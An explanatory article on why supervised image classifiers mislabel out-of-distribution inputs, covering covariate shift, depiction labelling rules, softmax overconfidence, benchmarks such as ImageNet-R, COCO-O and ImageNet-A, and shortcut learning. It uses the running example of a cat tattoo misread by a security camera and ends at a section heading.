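# Why supervised image classifiers fail on inputs unlike their training data

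## What is an image classifier asked to do, and when is its answer wrong?

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image, or a region of one, a label from a fixed list. Hospitals run classifiers on scans, phone makers run them on photo albums, and security firms use them to tell whether a camera has detected a person, an animal or a car. Most are neural networks, which compute the label through a long series of arithmetic steps using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by supervised learning. They collect images, pay people to label them correctly, and adjust the weights until the network's output matches the labels. A classifier trained this way can be right almost every time on images that resemble its training set and still mislabel most images that don't.

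An office building might have a camera above its entrance. When something moves, software cuts the moving part out of the frame and passes it to a classifier with four labels: person, cat, dog and vehicle. A woman in short sleeves walks in with a large cat tattoo on her forearm, and the classifier returns "cat".

No published report seems to describe exactly this mistake, so the example is only an illustration. Real cameras have made odder mistakes. In *The Camera That Mistook a Woman’s Jumper for a Car* (2021), the United Kingdom's Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner says the title's story is true. Hindustan Times' *Are Those Brake Lights or a House on Fire?* describes home-security cameras that tagged people as bears and turkeys.

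### What training optimises

A training set is a list of pairs $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$, where each $x$ is an image, stored as a grid of pixel values, and each $y$ is its label. Given an image, the network computes one positive number for each label, and the numbers sum to one (the function that produces them is the softmax). Write $p(y \mid x)$ for the number that goes to the correct label. The loss is a measure of how bad the output is, and the usual choice is

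$$\text{loss}(x, y) = -\ln p(y \mid x).$$

The loss is 0.11 when the correct label gets a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 when it gets 0.01. Training means computing the average loss on a batch of images, finding which direction to move each weight to lower that average, moving every weight a little in that direction, and repeating this many thousands of times. The loss is the procedure's only source of information about what a cat is. "Cat" is just the second entry in a list of four, so the classifier can learn to rely on any pattern of pixels that helps lower the loss for that entry.

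The share of training images that the finished classifier mislabels is its training error. A low training error proves little, because a network with enough weights can fit even the accidents of its training set. Developers care about the expected error, which is the chance of a mistake on a fresh image:

$$R_P(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\,f(x) \neq y\,].$$

Here $f$ is the classifier and $P$ is the training distribution, which is the process that produced the training images, including how often it produces each kind of image. If a tenth of the images show dogs, and most of the dogs stand on grass, both frequencies are part of $P$.

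Nobody can compute $R_P$ exactly, but a held-out test set gives a good estimate. Suppose that $n$ test images are drawn independently from $P$ and played no part in training. By Hoeffding's inequality, the measured error is then within $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ of the expected error with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 10,000 test images and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 1.4 percentage points, and it doesn't depend on how complicated the network is.

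The guarantee covers only $P$. The camera above the entrance produces images by a different process, $Q$, with its own lens, mounting height, weather and passers-by. To apply the test score to the entrance, the developer has to assume that $P$ and $Q$ are the same. *The Cross-Depiction Problem* (Cai, Corradi and colleagues, 2015) notes that recognition algorithms usually rest on this assumption, and *COCO-O* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) notes that real applications hardly ever satisfy it. When the assumption fails, the test score alone puts no limit on the error at the entrance. To bound that error, one also has to know something about how $P$ and $Q$ differ.

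Even a test set from the right entrance can hide the tattoo problem. Suppose the classifier errs on 2% of ordinary images, and one image in a thousand shows somebody with an animal tattoo, which the classifier always gets wrong. A test set of 10,000 images would contain about ten of these. They would raise the overall error from 2% to about 2.1%, which is well within the 1.4-point margin, so a developer who looks only at the average would have no reason to suspect a problem.

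### Inputs unlike the training data

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that the training distribution never or almost never produces. This definition is vague, because there is no natural line between a rare input and an OOD one. Classifiers get some OOD inputs right and also misclassify some ordinary inputs, so an input being OOD doesn't mean it is misclassified.

One way inputs can depart from the training distribution is covariate shift, in which the inputs look different but the correct label for each stays the same. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) give a clear example in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. They trained classifiers on 200,000 Google StreetView pictures of shopfronts, taken in the United States, Mexico and Canada in 2019, to identify which of 20 types of business each showed. Then they tested the classifiers on shopfronts in France. A French pharmacy is still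 a pharmacy, but it looks different from the street, and error rates roughly doubled. Pictures from earlier years or from an older camera system raised error rates much less, possibly because they contained no conspicuous difference.

New-class shift occurs when a classifier receives inputs whose correct label is not on its list. For example, if a fox walks past the entrance and the list contains only person, cat, dog and vehicle, every available label is wrong. The only acceptable response is to abstain, which means returning no label and passing the image to a person or another system.

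The tattooed woman is an example of covariate shift, at least for the security firm, because her correct label, "person", is on the list but she looks different from the people in the training set. Unlike fog or darkness, which remove evidence for the right label, a tattoo leaves that evidence (a face, a torso, a pair of legs) in place and adds evidence for a wrong label that is also on the list. Most of the image is ordinary, except for one patch of skin that resembles a familiar thing in an unfamiliar place.

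### The right answer depends on the job

Whether a label is correct depends on both the image and the labelling rule, and people with different jobs want different rules.

Whether a label is wrong can depend on what it is used for, even when the image is the same. Suppose a photo shows a woman with a cat tattoo at the entrance to a building. A firm that counts pedestrians needs the label "person", and so does anyone who wants an alarm when somebody enters the building at night. For them "cat" is an error, and a serious one if the system ignores animals. But someone searching for images of cats may be delighted to find the tattoo, and a search engine that left the photo out would have failed that user.

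Part of the conflict comes from requiring a single label for the whole image. Cai and colleagues separate two tasks that people often group together as recognition. Classification determines whether an image contains an object of some class. Detection also locates the object, normally by drawing a rectangle, called a bounding box, around it. R-CNN, a detector they tested, works in three steps. A search procedure selects around 2,000 regions that might contain an object of any kind, a neural network turns each region into a list of numbers, and a simple classifier for each class scores those numbers. For the image of the woman at the entrance, such a detector could report a large box around her labeled "person" and a small box on her forearm labeled "cat". The pedestrian counter would use the "person" label, and the image search would use the "cat" label.

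This is a real improvement, but it mostly shifts the difficulty to the individual regions. One of the 2,000 regions may well contain the tattoo and hardly any of the arm, which leaves very little to show that the cat is ink. A system that raises an alarm for stray animals would still raise one. Adding the relation between the two boxes doesn't help much either. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (Kuznetsova, Rom and colleagues, 2018) describes photographs in which annotators marked relations such as "girl, on, horse". By analogy, a system might report "cat, on, woman", but that would fit a cat asleep on somebody's lap as well as a tattoo.

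We still need to distinguish an object from a depiction of it, meaning any picture or model of the object, such as a tattoo, a print on a shirt, a poster or a statue. Dataset makers chose rules for handling depictions to suit their own purposes, and these rules contradict one another.

ImageNet is the photograph collection on which researchers have trained and compared classifiers since the early 2010s. Its makers told annotators to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc.", as Hendrycks and colleagues report. For a classifier trained on the result, then, drawn cats are close to absent from $P$. Hendrycks and colleagues set out to do the reverse. Their test set, ImageNet-R (the R stands for renditions), contains 30,000 images of 200 ImageNet classes in the form of cartoons, origami, embroidery, toys, sculptures, graffiti and so on. "Tattoo" is on their list of search terms. They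 searched Flickr for a class name together with a style, had crowd workers pick out the true renditions of that class, and had graduate students go through what remained to remove wrong labels and any image that carried more than one label. The correct answer for every image is the thing depicted. Under this rule a photograph of a forearm with a tattooed cat is a photograph of a cat, and "person" would count as a mistake. (It isn't even available: ImageNet's thousand labels include a scuba diver and a baseball player but no general label for a person.)

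Open Images, a Google dataset of about nine million photographs, labels depictions in a way that is more useful to a security firm. Annotators drew boxes around objects of 600 classes and marked an attribute if the object was "a depiction such as a cartoon, drawing, or statue". Google's documentation, *Subset with Bounding Boxes (600 classes)*, defines the attribute as "not a real physical instance". Neither wording mentions tattoos, but a tattoo fits both. Kuznetsova and colleagues found the attribute on 5.45% of the boxes in the training portion, or roughly 800,000 of 14.6 million. Depictions are evidently common in ordinary photographs, and someone who builds a classifier from this data can drop them, keep them, or give them their own label. But the class label on a drawn cat is still "cat", so a developer who uses the class labels and ignores the attribute trains the classifier to make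 the mistake in the example.

The Purdue CAM2 Project's *CAM2 Image Labeling Guidelines* give a third rule, which is to label objects in pictures, posters and signs if they are photorealistic and to skip cartoons and symbols. This spares annotators from boxing every logo. Under this rule, a finely shaded portrait of a cat would be labeled a cat, but an outline of the same cat would get no label. A life-size photograph of a model in a shop window would also be labeled a person, though a pedestrian counter should not count it.

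Besides covariate shift and new-class shift, a classifier can go wrong when the rule used to label its training set differs from the rule the user has in mind. It may then reproduce its training labels perfectly and still give the user the wrong answer. Adding more images labelled under the same rule will only make the classifier follow that rule more consistently.

### Two opposite errors with depictions

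A classifier can make two kinds of error with a depiction. It can fail to recognise the depicted object, as when it labels a drawing of a horse "umbrella" or a detector draws no box around the horse. It can also mistake the depiction for the object itself, as at the office entrance. Researchers have studied the first error far more than the second, largely because people are so good at recognising depicted objects. We can name a horse in a photograph, a cave painting or a child's scribble, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite evidence that people recognise scenes in line drawings as quickly and accurately as in photographs. Cai and colleagues call the challenge of matching this ability the cross-depiction problem.

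They tested it in 2015, when neural networks had only recently overtaken older methods. Their dataset, Photo-Art-50, has 50 classes of 90 to 138 images each, about half photographs and half artwork. For each class they picked 30 training images at random from photographs, artwork or a mixture, tested on the rest, and repeated this five times. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of their methods. SIFT is an older technique that describes an image by counting small local patterns. The part graph describes an object by up to two appearances for each of eight parts and by the distances between the parts. The neural network was already trained on ImageNet photographs, and only a simple classifier on top of it learned from the 30 images per class.

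| Training images | Test images | SIFT patterns | Part graph | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Photographs | 84 | 85 | 97 |
| Mixture | Photographs | 80 | 90 | 96 |
| Artwork | Photographs | 64 | 83 | 91 |
| Artwork | Artwork | 74 | 89 | 89 |
| Mixture | Artwork | 69 | 89 | 87 |
| Photographs | Artwork | 44 | 83 | 73 |

The neural network was the best of the three on photographs, but it lost 24 points when the test images changed to art. SIFT lost 40, and the part graph lost only 2. Cai and colleagues therefore argue that the arrangement of an object's parts identifies it across media better than its surface appearance does. Their own detection results weaken this argument, though it may still be right. When the part graph had to locate objects as well as name them, its score fell from 89 on photographs to 71 on artwork, and a rival part-based method did about as well.

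To explain the losses, they also used heavily compressed versions of the raw images to compare distances between the average photograph of a class, the average artwork of that class, and the averages of other classes in the same medium. In 67% of the comparisons, the average photograph and average artwork of one class were further apart than the averages of two different classes in the same medium. By that measure, a painted horse is often further from a photographed horse than a photographed dog is. This evidence is suggestive at best, because raw pixels are a crude measure of similarity and a trained network measures it quite differently.

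Finding people in paintings turned out to be harder than naming objects. Cai and colleagues measured it with average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rises when a detector finds the objects annotators marked and falls when it draws boxes where there are none. On a collection of people in artwork, R-CNN scored 26 after its developers' usual final round of training on photographs. It scored 40 when the final round used artwork instead, which is still far from reliable.

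ImageNet-R showed the same failure at a larger scale. ResNet-50, the standard network of the time, mislabelled 7.9% of ordinary ImageNet photographs from the 200 classes and 63.9% of the renditions. ResNet-152, a larger network of the same family, mislabelled 58.7% of the renditions. Prior training on a version of ImageNet with about ten times as many labelled images lowered the error rate on renditions only slightly, from 63.9% to 62.8%, and Hendrycks and colleagues connect this with ImageNet's lack of renditions. The lowest error rate in their comparison, 53.2%, came from a network trained on deliberately distorted copies of its photographs. These 2020 figures pool every style from origami to video games, so they don't include a separate error rate for tattoos.

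COCO-O tests object detectors on images unlike those in COCO, a widely used collection of everyday photographs with boxes around 80 kinds of object, including people and cats. Mao and colleagues collected 6,782 more images of the same 80 kinds in six categories: weather, painting, handmade objects, cartoon, tattoo and sketch. The tattoo category has 918 images and 1,489 boxes. They measured performance by mean average precision (mAP), which averages the average-precision score over classes and over stricter and looser requirements for how closely a box must fit. Faster R-CNN, a successor of R-CNN and a common baseline, scored 37.4 on COCO and averaged 16.4 over the six categories. It scored 25.1 on rain, snow and fog, 10.1 on tattoos and 9.8 on sketches, its lowest score.

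Improvements that worked elsewhere also helped less with tattoos. When Mao and colleagues replaced the part of Faster R-CNN that extracts features with a more modern one, the average score over the six headings rose from 16.4 to 24.9, but the tattoo score rose only from 10.1 to 13.0. They say tattoos are hard partly because some are plain black, they can have even less detail than cartoons, and they bend with the body. The best detector in the comparison was EVA, a model with about a billion weights and far more training data, which scored 57.8 on COCO-O and 64.2 on COCO. Mao and colleagues warn that models of this kind may have been trained on such images, in which case the images would no longer be OOD.

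The score of 10.1 on tattoos may be good news for the camera at the entrance. A low score means that the detector seldom finds the depicted object, and a security firm would be happy for its detector to overlook a tattoo of a cat. In the examples that Mao and colleagues show, Faster R-CNN likewise left most of the objects without a box. Two other detectors, DETR and YOLOX-S, put boxes in meaningless places or gave them the wrong label, and those errors would be less acceptable to the firm.

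The benchmark may even penalise the answer that the firm wants. It has 1,489 boxes on 918 images. Boxing both a wearer and a drawing in every image would take at least 1,836, so the annotators cannot have done that. Wherever a visible wearer has no box, the benchmark counts a correct detection of "person" as a false alarm.

None of these experiments measures how often a classifier mistakes a depiction for the real object. In ImageNet-R and COCO-O, "cat" is the correct label for a depicted cat, so a classifier that calls every cat tattoo a cat gets full marks for those images. A classifier could therefore improve on either benchmark while making more mistakes at the entrance. The improvement doesn't have to cause more mistakes, because a detector might report both the drawn cat and the woman, but the score wouldn't show which had happened. To find out, a tester would need photographs of tattooed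 people labelled "person", preferably alongside photographs of the same people with the tattoo covered, and would count how often covering it changes the answer.

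## Why does the classifier give a familiar label, often with high confidence?

The classifier above the entrance assigns one of its four labels to every possible image. The network computes a score for each label, and the software picks the label with the highest score. One label always scores highest, whether the camera has caught a woman, a fox or a plastic bag.

The set of possible images is far larger than any training set. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so there are about $10^{362{,}500}$ possible images. Nearly all of them look like static. Training fits the network to the labels of perhaps a million images, and its label for any other image follows from how the function it learned extends between and beyond those examples.

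### How scores become confidence

The raw scores are called logits. Softmax turns them into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of label $k$. The largest of the probabilities is the classifier's confidence.

Suppose an ordinary pedestrian gets logits of 6 for person, 1 for cat, 0 for dog and 0 for vehicle. The exponentials are about 403, 2.7, 1 and 1, which sum to 408, so "person" gets 403/408, or 0.99. Then the tattooed woman reaches for the door, and the software cuts out a close view of her arm. The logits, in the same order, are now 3, 5, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 20, 148, 2.7 and 1, so "cat" gets 148/172, or 0.86.

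| Image | Logits (person, cat, dog, vehicle) | Person | Cat | Dog | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pedestrian | 6, 1, 0, 0 | 0.988 | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Tattooed arm | 3, 5, 1, 0 | 0.117 | 0.862 | 0.016 | 0.006 |
| Tattooed arm, each logit lowered by 10 | −7, −5, −9, −10 | 0.117 | 0.862 | 0.016 | 0.006 |

Lowering every logit by 10 multiplies every exponential by $e^{-10}$, which cancels out of the fraction, so the last two rows have the same probabilities. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If the logit for "cat" is 2 higher than the logit for "person", "cat" is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable, however high or low the two logits are.

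If we read a logit as the amount of evidence for a label, the second row describes an image with fair evidence for a cat and somewhat less for a person, while the third describes an image with almost no evidence for anything. Softmax gives both a confidence of 0.86, so the confidence doesn't reflect how weak the total evidence is in the third row. But the training loss depends only on the probabilities, so training doesn't force the overall level of the logits to mean anything. The level may still carry some information, which is why some OOD detectors use raw logits.

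For images from the training distribution $P$, a score of 0.86 can roughly mean an 86% chance that the image shows a cat, because the average loss is lowest when the probabilities match how often each label goes with images of that kind. In the training set, whiskers and pointed ears next to bare skin presumably meant a cat in somebody's arms, so "cat" was a sensible answer. At the entrance, however, the same pattern can come from ink, and the frequencies in $P$ don't show how often it does.

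Training also tends to raise confidence. The loss on an image keeps falling as the gap between the correct logit and the others grows, and it never reaches zero. (Its derivative with respect to the correct logit is $p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability given to the correct label, so it is still −0.01 when $p$ is 0.99.) A network with enough weights to fit its training set therefore tends to produce large gaps between logits, and no term in the loss penalises large gaps on images outside that set.

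### Far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that confidence can get as close to one as you like for a large family of networks. These networks, which include ResNet-50, use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

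Take an image $x$ and multiply every pixel value by the same factor $\alpha$. Write $f_k$ for the logit of label $k$. Then for almost every $x$, and for any $\varepsilon > 0$ however small, there is a factor $\alpha$ and a label $k$ such that

$$\frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(\alpha x)}} \ge 1 - \varepsilon,$$

and the confidence tends to one as $\alpha$ grows without limit. The theorem needs one mild condition, roughly that no two labels have logits that respond to the pixels in exactly the same way.

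The proof starts from the fact that such a network, apart from its ReLUs, does little more than multiply by fixed weights and add constants. As long as no ReLU switches between passing a number on and blocking it, each logit is a linear function of the pixel values plus a constant. The points where ReLUs switch divide the input space into finitely many flat-sided convex regions, each with its own linear functions. As $\alpha$ grows, $\alpha x$ moves outwards along a straight line. A straight line can't leave a convex region and re-enter it, so after finitely many crossings $\alpha x$ stays in one region. From then on, each logit has the form $\alpha s_k + a_k$, and the gap between the logit with the largest slope $s_k$ and every other logit grows linearly with $\alpha$.

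Softmax converts a larger lead into higher confidence. If the lead grows by 0.5 per unit of $\alpha$, it is about 5 at $\alpha = 10$ and about 10 at $\alpha = 20$. With four labels, a lead of 5 over every other label gives a confidence of at least 0.98, and a lead of 10 gives more than 0.9998.

Softmax is only part of the cause. Hein and colleagues also examined radial basis function networks, an older design in which each logit is a sum of terms that shrink with distance from the training images. Far from all of those images, every logit is close to zero, so softmax gives each of the $K$ labels a probability close to $1/K$. Softmax produces extreme confidence far from the data only if the gaps between logits keep growing, as they do in ReLU networks.

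Pixel values have a fixed range, though, usually scaled to run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to images. To test how much this matters, they generated images of random noise and scaled up each one until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. They then moved the out-of-range values back into the permitted range. Confidence stayed above 95% for 98.7% of the images given to the MNIST network and 99.9% of those given to the CIFAR-10 network.

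So a classifier can also give absurdly confident answers on images that a camera could in principle record, but these images are strange. At a factor of 8.1, about seven in eight pixel values end up at the maximum, leaving a nearly white picture with specks in it. The theorem has little bearing on the tattoo, since ink doesn't make an arm brighter than a camera can record.

### Drift towards a constant guess

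Unfamiliar content within the normal range of brightness often has the opposite effect. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's predictions tend to drift towards a constant, which is usually close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. For a classifier trained with the usual loss, that guess gives each label a probability equal to its share of the training set. If half of the security firm's training images showed people and the rest were split among cats, dogs and vehicles, a very strange image would tend to be labelled "person" with a confidence of around 0.5.

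The experiments covered eight datasets, mostly of images, whose test data differed from the training data. Some test images had added noise, while others were sketches or ImageNet-R renditions. To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, Kang and colleagues trained a simple second classifier to tell its images from the training images. A score of 0.5 meant it could not tell them apart, and a score of 1 meant it could do so perfectly. As this score rose, the original network's predictions moved closer, on average, to the blind guess. The pattern held for three loss functions, and for text as well as images.

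Kang and colleagues trace the drift to the size of the features, the values the network computes from the image on the way to the logits. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's features by weights and adds constants called biases. After training, the weights respond mainly to the fairly small set of feature patterns that training images produce. An unfamiliar image's patterns only partly match this set, so the products are smaller, and the shrinkage compounds from layer to layer. By the last layers, most of the result comes from the biases. Kang and colleagues computed the output from the biases alone and found that it closely matched the blind guess. They measured the shrinkage in small networks on rotated digits and noisy photographs, and in a ResNet-50 on renditions and sketches. They also derived a similar result mathematically, but only for a simplified kind of network.

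The two results are compatible because they describe different changes to the input. Scaling up an image's pixel values strengthens whatever response the network already has to it. Changing the image's content while keeping the pixels in range usually weakens the response, because the new content matches the weights less well. The theorem covers scaling, and holds only in the limit and for ReLU networks. The drift concerns changes in content, and is an average tendency over many images that may not hold for a particular image.

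Confidence often falls only a little on unfamiliar images. Hein and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.95 on ordinary test photographs, 0.80 on photographs of house numbers and 0.83 on smoothed random noise. Guessing blindly among the ten classes would give a confidence of 0.10. Someone who saw only the output would still have taken most of the answers on the unfamiliar images seriously.

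Kang and colleagues also report two cases in which the predictions moved away from the blind guess. In the first, they gave a digit classifier adversarial inputs, which are images altered slightly to cause a mistake, and these produced larger features than the originals. The second case was a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. Blurring the photographs led to the expected drift, but scattering isolated noisy pixels over them raised the estimated ages instead. Kang and colleagues aren't sure why, but they suggest that the network had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

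The cat tattoo is probably more like the noisy faces than the blurred ones. A forearm covered in ink is unusual in a picture of a person, but the ink forms the sort of lines that raised the "cat" logit during training, so there is no particular reason for the features to shrink.

An ordinary classifier wouldn't abstain even if its output drifted all the way to the blind guess. Kang and colleagues gave one an extra option to abstain, and it almost never did, however unfamiliar the images became. Abstaining had never been the correct answer for a training image, so it had no weight in the blind guess.

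### Photographs chosen because they fool networks

A network can make many confident mistakes that an average doesn't show. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), some of whom later made ImageNet-R, looked for such mistakes in *Natural Adversarial Examples* and assembled two collections of unaltered photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong. The scores below come from networks from 2021 or earlier and are best read as historical results.

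ImageNet-O tests new-class shift with 2,000 photographs of things outside ImageNet's usual thousand classes. To find them, the team started from a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, removed the usual thousand, and ran a ResNet-50 on the rest. They kept photographs that the network assigned to one of the thousand labels with high confidence, then picked out the clear ones by hand. The collection includes a Tyrannosaurus, for which the nearest available label is "triceratops".

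To score a network, they mixed these photographs with ordinary ones and ranked them all from the network's least confident prediction to its most confident. If low confidence were a good sign of an unknown class, the ImageNet-O photographs would come first. They measured the ranking by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100 for a perfect ranking and about 16.7 for a random one. ResNet-50 scored 16.2, but this is weak evidence because the team had chosen the photographs for their effect on a ResNet-50. Networks that weren't used to choose the photographs provide better evidence, and they did about as badly. DenseNet-121 scored 16.1 and VGG-19 scored 16.8. The best network tested, a vision transformer called DeiT-base, scored 24.8.

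ImageNet-A tests classifiers under covariate shift. It contains 7,500 photographs from 200 ImageNet classes, downloaded from websites such as Flickr and iNaturalist. It excludes every photograph that either of two ResNet-50s labelled correctly in any of ten croppings, or for which either network gave the correct label a probability above 15%. The remaining photographs were filtered further and checked by hand. Its creators estimate that graduate students could label about 90% of the final set correctly. Ordinary classifiers get at least 90% right on the usual photographs of these classes, but on ImageNet-A a newly trained ResNet-50 got 2.2% right, the larger ResNet-152 got 6.1%, and DeiT-base got 28.2%.

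Pretraining on about 14 million ordinary labelled photographs raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A only from 2.2% to 11.4%. Training the model further on four-fifths of ImageNet-A did not clearly improve its accuracy on the remaining fifth.

These percentages don't measure how often such mistakes occur in ordinary use. Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded 81,413 photographs of dragonflies, for example, and 8,925 of them, or 11%, passed the first filter. Some of those may have had the wrong tag, and only 80 made it into the final collection. The work showed that clear, natural photographs can fool many networks at once, but it did not show that most photographs do.

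While looking through tens of thousands of candidate images, they noticed that a visual feature of a familiar class could be enough to produce its label. Thin lines radiating from a point, for example, could lead to "harvestman", a long-legged relative of spiders. Other mistakes had no such pattern. Across a sequence of frames showing one swimming alligator, the label jumped between unrelated classes, and the networks labeled other pictures of it "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel".

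### Scattered errors and the tattoo

Labels can be as erratic across a whole category of unfamiliar images as they were for the alligator. *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?* (Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee, 2026) tested two ImageNet networks, ResNet-50 and the smaller MobileNetV2, on 100 pictures of rangoli, a South Asian decorative art of geometric and floral patterns, and 100 microscope images. ImageNet has no label for either. ResNet-50's most common label for each set covered only 22% of the rangoli pictures and 15% of the microscope images, and MobileNetV2's covered 14% and 12%. The five most common labels together covered 37–63% of the images, compared with 89–99% for photographs of cats, dogs and cars.

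The gap is partly an artefact, because Ponde and colleagues merged cat breeds, dog breeds and car types into broader groups before counting. Their samples were also small, and they call their findings indicative. But the networks' internal features followed the same pattern, in that two rangoli pictures tended to produce less similar features than two cat pictures.

Predicted labels can scatter even when the classifier's output drifts towards one constant guess. ImageNet has roughly equal numbers of images for each of its thousand labels, so the constant guess gives every label nearly the same probability, and a small accidental resemblance can decide which label ranks first. That resemblance will differ from one rangoli to the next. If a single label dominated the training set, the same weak response would more often produce that label.

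A digit classifier makes a cleaner test because none of its ten labels could be right for a photograph of a frog. Hein and colleagues gave their MNIST network several kinds of image that contained no digits. They also trained a second version to assign equal probabilities to all ten digits when given noise, including noise adjusted to make it overconfident. The table gives the average confidence of both networks.

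| Images | Standard training | With extra training on noise |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Handwritten letters | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Pictures of clothing | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs in grey | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Noise | 0.46 | 0.10 |

The standard network was moderately confident even about photographs. The extra training lowered that confidence to 0.10, the level of a blind guess, but hardly changed the network's confidence about letters. Letters consist of the same pen strokes as digits, and some, such as O and I, have nearly the same shapes as digits. Teaching a network to be unsure about noise does little to lower its confidence about images that contain real features of a known label.

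*Neural Expansion* (2026) reports another experiment, in which a digit network received CIFAR-10 photographs, shrunk and turned grey. If the network labelled a photograph "3", for example, the researchers drew straight lines through the space of images from training examples of 3 to the photograph, and checked whether the label stayed "3" all the way. The label stayed the same on about 89% of the lines to real test digits, but on about 10% of the lines to photographs. On most of the other lines, the label changed on the way and changed back before the end. The photographs labelled "3" therefore seem to lie in outlying pockets of the "3" region, which training never required the network to get right and which mostly can't be reached from actual 3s in a straight line without leaving the region. The experiment didn't measure confidence, or how the photographs were spread over the ten digits.

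Cat tattoos should produce results more like those for the letters than those for the photographs or the rangoli. Ears, eyes, whiskers and a cat's outline all belong to one label on the security firm's list, and every cat tattoo has some of them. Most of the mistakes would therefore be "cat" rather than spread across the labels, and the confidence needn't be low. A firm that searched its records for low-confidence or inconsistent labels could find the plastic bags and miss the tattoos.

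No experiment described here tested this directly, and the result surely depends on the tattoo. Networks often don't recognise drawn animals, as ResNet-50's failures on ImageNet-R show. A few abstract strokes on a forearm may only lower the network's confidence in "person". A detailed portrait of a cat that fills most of the frame is much more likely to produce logits like the 3 and 5 in the worked example.

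## Why do its learned features not tell a picture of a cat from a cat?

Suppose that every training image with cat-like fur, ears and eyes is labeled "cat", and that nobody in the training images has such a pattern on their skin or clothes. At least two rules then fit the data perfectly. One returns "cat" when cat features are present, and the other when a live cat is present. The security firm wants the second rule, but both can give the training images the same probabilities and so have the same loss.

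A held-out test from the same source hardly separates them either. Let $f$ and $g$ be the two rules and let $D$ be the set of images on which they disagree. They make the same mistakes everywhere else, so

$$|R_P(f) - R_P(g)| \le \Pr_P[D].$$

If one image in 100,000 from the training distribution shows a depicted cat, the two expected errors differ by at most 0.001 percentage points. At that rate, a test set of 10,000 images has about a 90% chance of containing no depicted cats. At the entrance in the earlier example, one image in 1,000 showed an animal tattoo, so the difference there can be as large as 0.1 percentage points.

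Researchers call this underspecification, because the training data don't determine which of many rules the network learns. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Here the shortcut is the presence of cat features, and the training data would even favour it if the annotators labelled drawn cats "cat".

### Easy rules come first

When two rules have the same loss, which one the network learns depends largely on how easy each is to learn. Training changes the weights a little at a time, so a feature that needs only small changes starts to lower the loss early, leaving less for other features to reduce. An untrained network with four labels gives the correct one a probability of about 0.25. Once an easy feature has raised that to 0.99, the slope of the loss has shrunk from −0.75 to −0.01, and the image's effect on the weights is about 75 times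 weaker. A harder feature that would have worked just as well may never develop. This tendency to learn simple rules is called simplicity bias.

Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026) describe a striking case in *Anatomy of a Failure*. They imaged slices of prostate tissue with an infrared microscope, which records ten bands that depend on the tissue's chemistry. Then they stained the same slices with the dye that pathologists normally use and took colour images. On each set they trained a ResNet-50 to say whether a small tile of tissue contained a tumour, keeping the test patients separate from the training patients, and they averaged the results over 15 random splits. The infrared images hold more information, but the infrared network got 76.4% of test tiles right and the other network got 83.9%. (The 95% intervals are about five and four points either way, so they overlap slightly.)

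The infrared images did contain the information needed for the task. When the team converted them into artificial stained images, a classifier trained on those scored 83.2%. To test what the infrared network was using instead, they removed all spatial detail from each tile, leaving only its average spectrum, and trained again. Accuracy fell by less than 0.5%, while the same treatment lowered accuracy on the stained images by more than 20%. So the infrared network had learned little of use beyond the average chemistry of the tile, although it could have learned the shapes of cells and glands. Oh and colleagues attribute this to simplicity bias, and they report that current methods for making networks more robust did not solve the problem. The study covers one organ and one task, but the comparison is unusually well controlled because both networks learned from the same tissue.

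For the entrance camera, the easy features are probably the ears, eyes and fur, each of which a network can detect from a small part of the picture. The network would have to combine information from much more of the picture to establish that a cat is solid, alive and of a plausible size, and doing so would not have improved its performance in training.

### The leopard-print sofa

Khurshudov (2015) describes a test similar to the tattoo example in a blog post called *Suddenly, a leopard print sofa appears…*. He gave CaffeNet, a network trained on ImageNet, a photograph of a leopard-print sofa, and it returned class 290, which is "jaguar" in ImageNet's usual numbering. Several commercial services also failed, though he had rotated the picture 90 degrees for at least some of them.

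Khurshudov's explanation, which he offers as a guess after testing only one sofa, starts from ImageNet's separate labels for leopards, jaguars and cheetahs. These animals have rather similar bodies but different coats. A jaguar has large rings of spots with a smaller spot inside, a leopard has smaller rings, and a cheetah has plain spots. The animal's outline changes with its pose, but its coat looks much the same from any side, so counting spots of the right kind is an easy way to get the label right. ImageNet had too few leopard-print sofas for this to cause many errors.

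The design of CaffeNet and ResNet-50 makes his guess more plausible. Both are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small filters across the image. Each filter responds to a local pattern, such as an edge or a spot, wherever it occurs. Later layers combine these responses over larger areas, and ResNet-50 averages its last features over the whole image. Such a network can easily form a feature that amounts to "many spots somewhere", but it has to build up a feature for "four legs under a body" over many layers, because that feature depends on how the parts are arranged.

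### A cat with an elephant's skin

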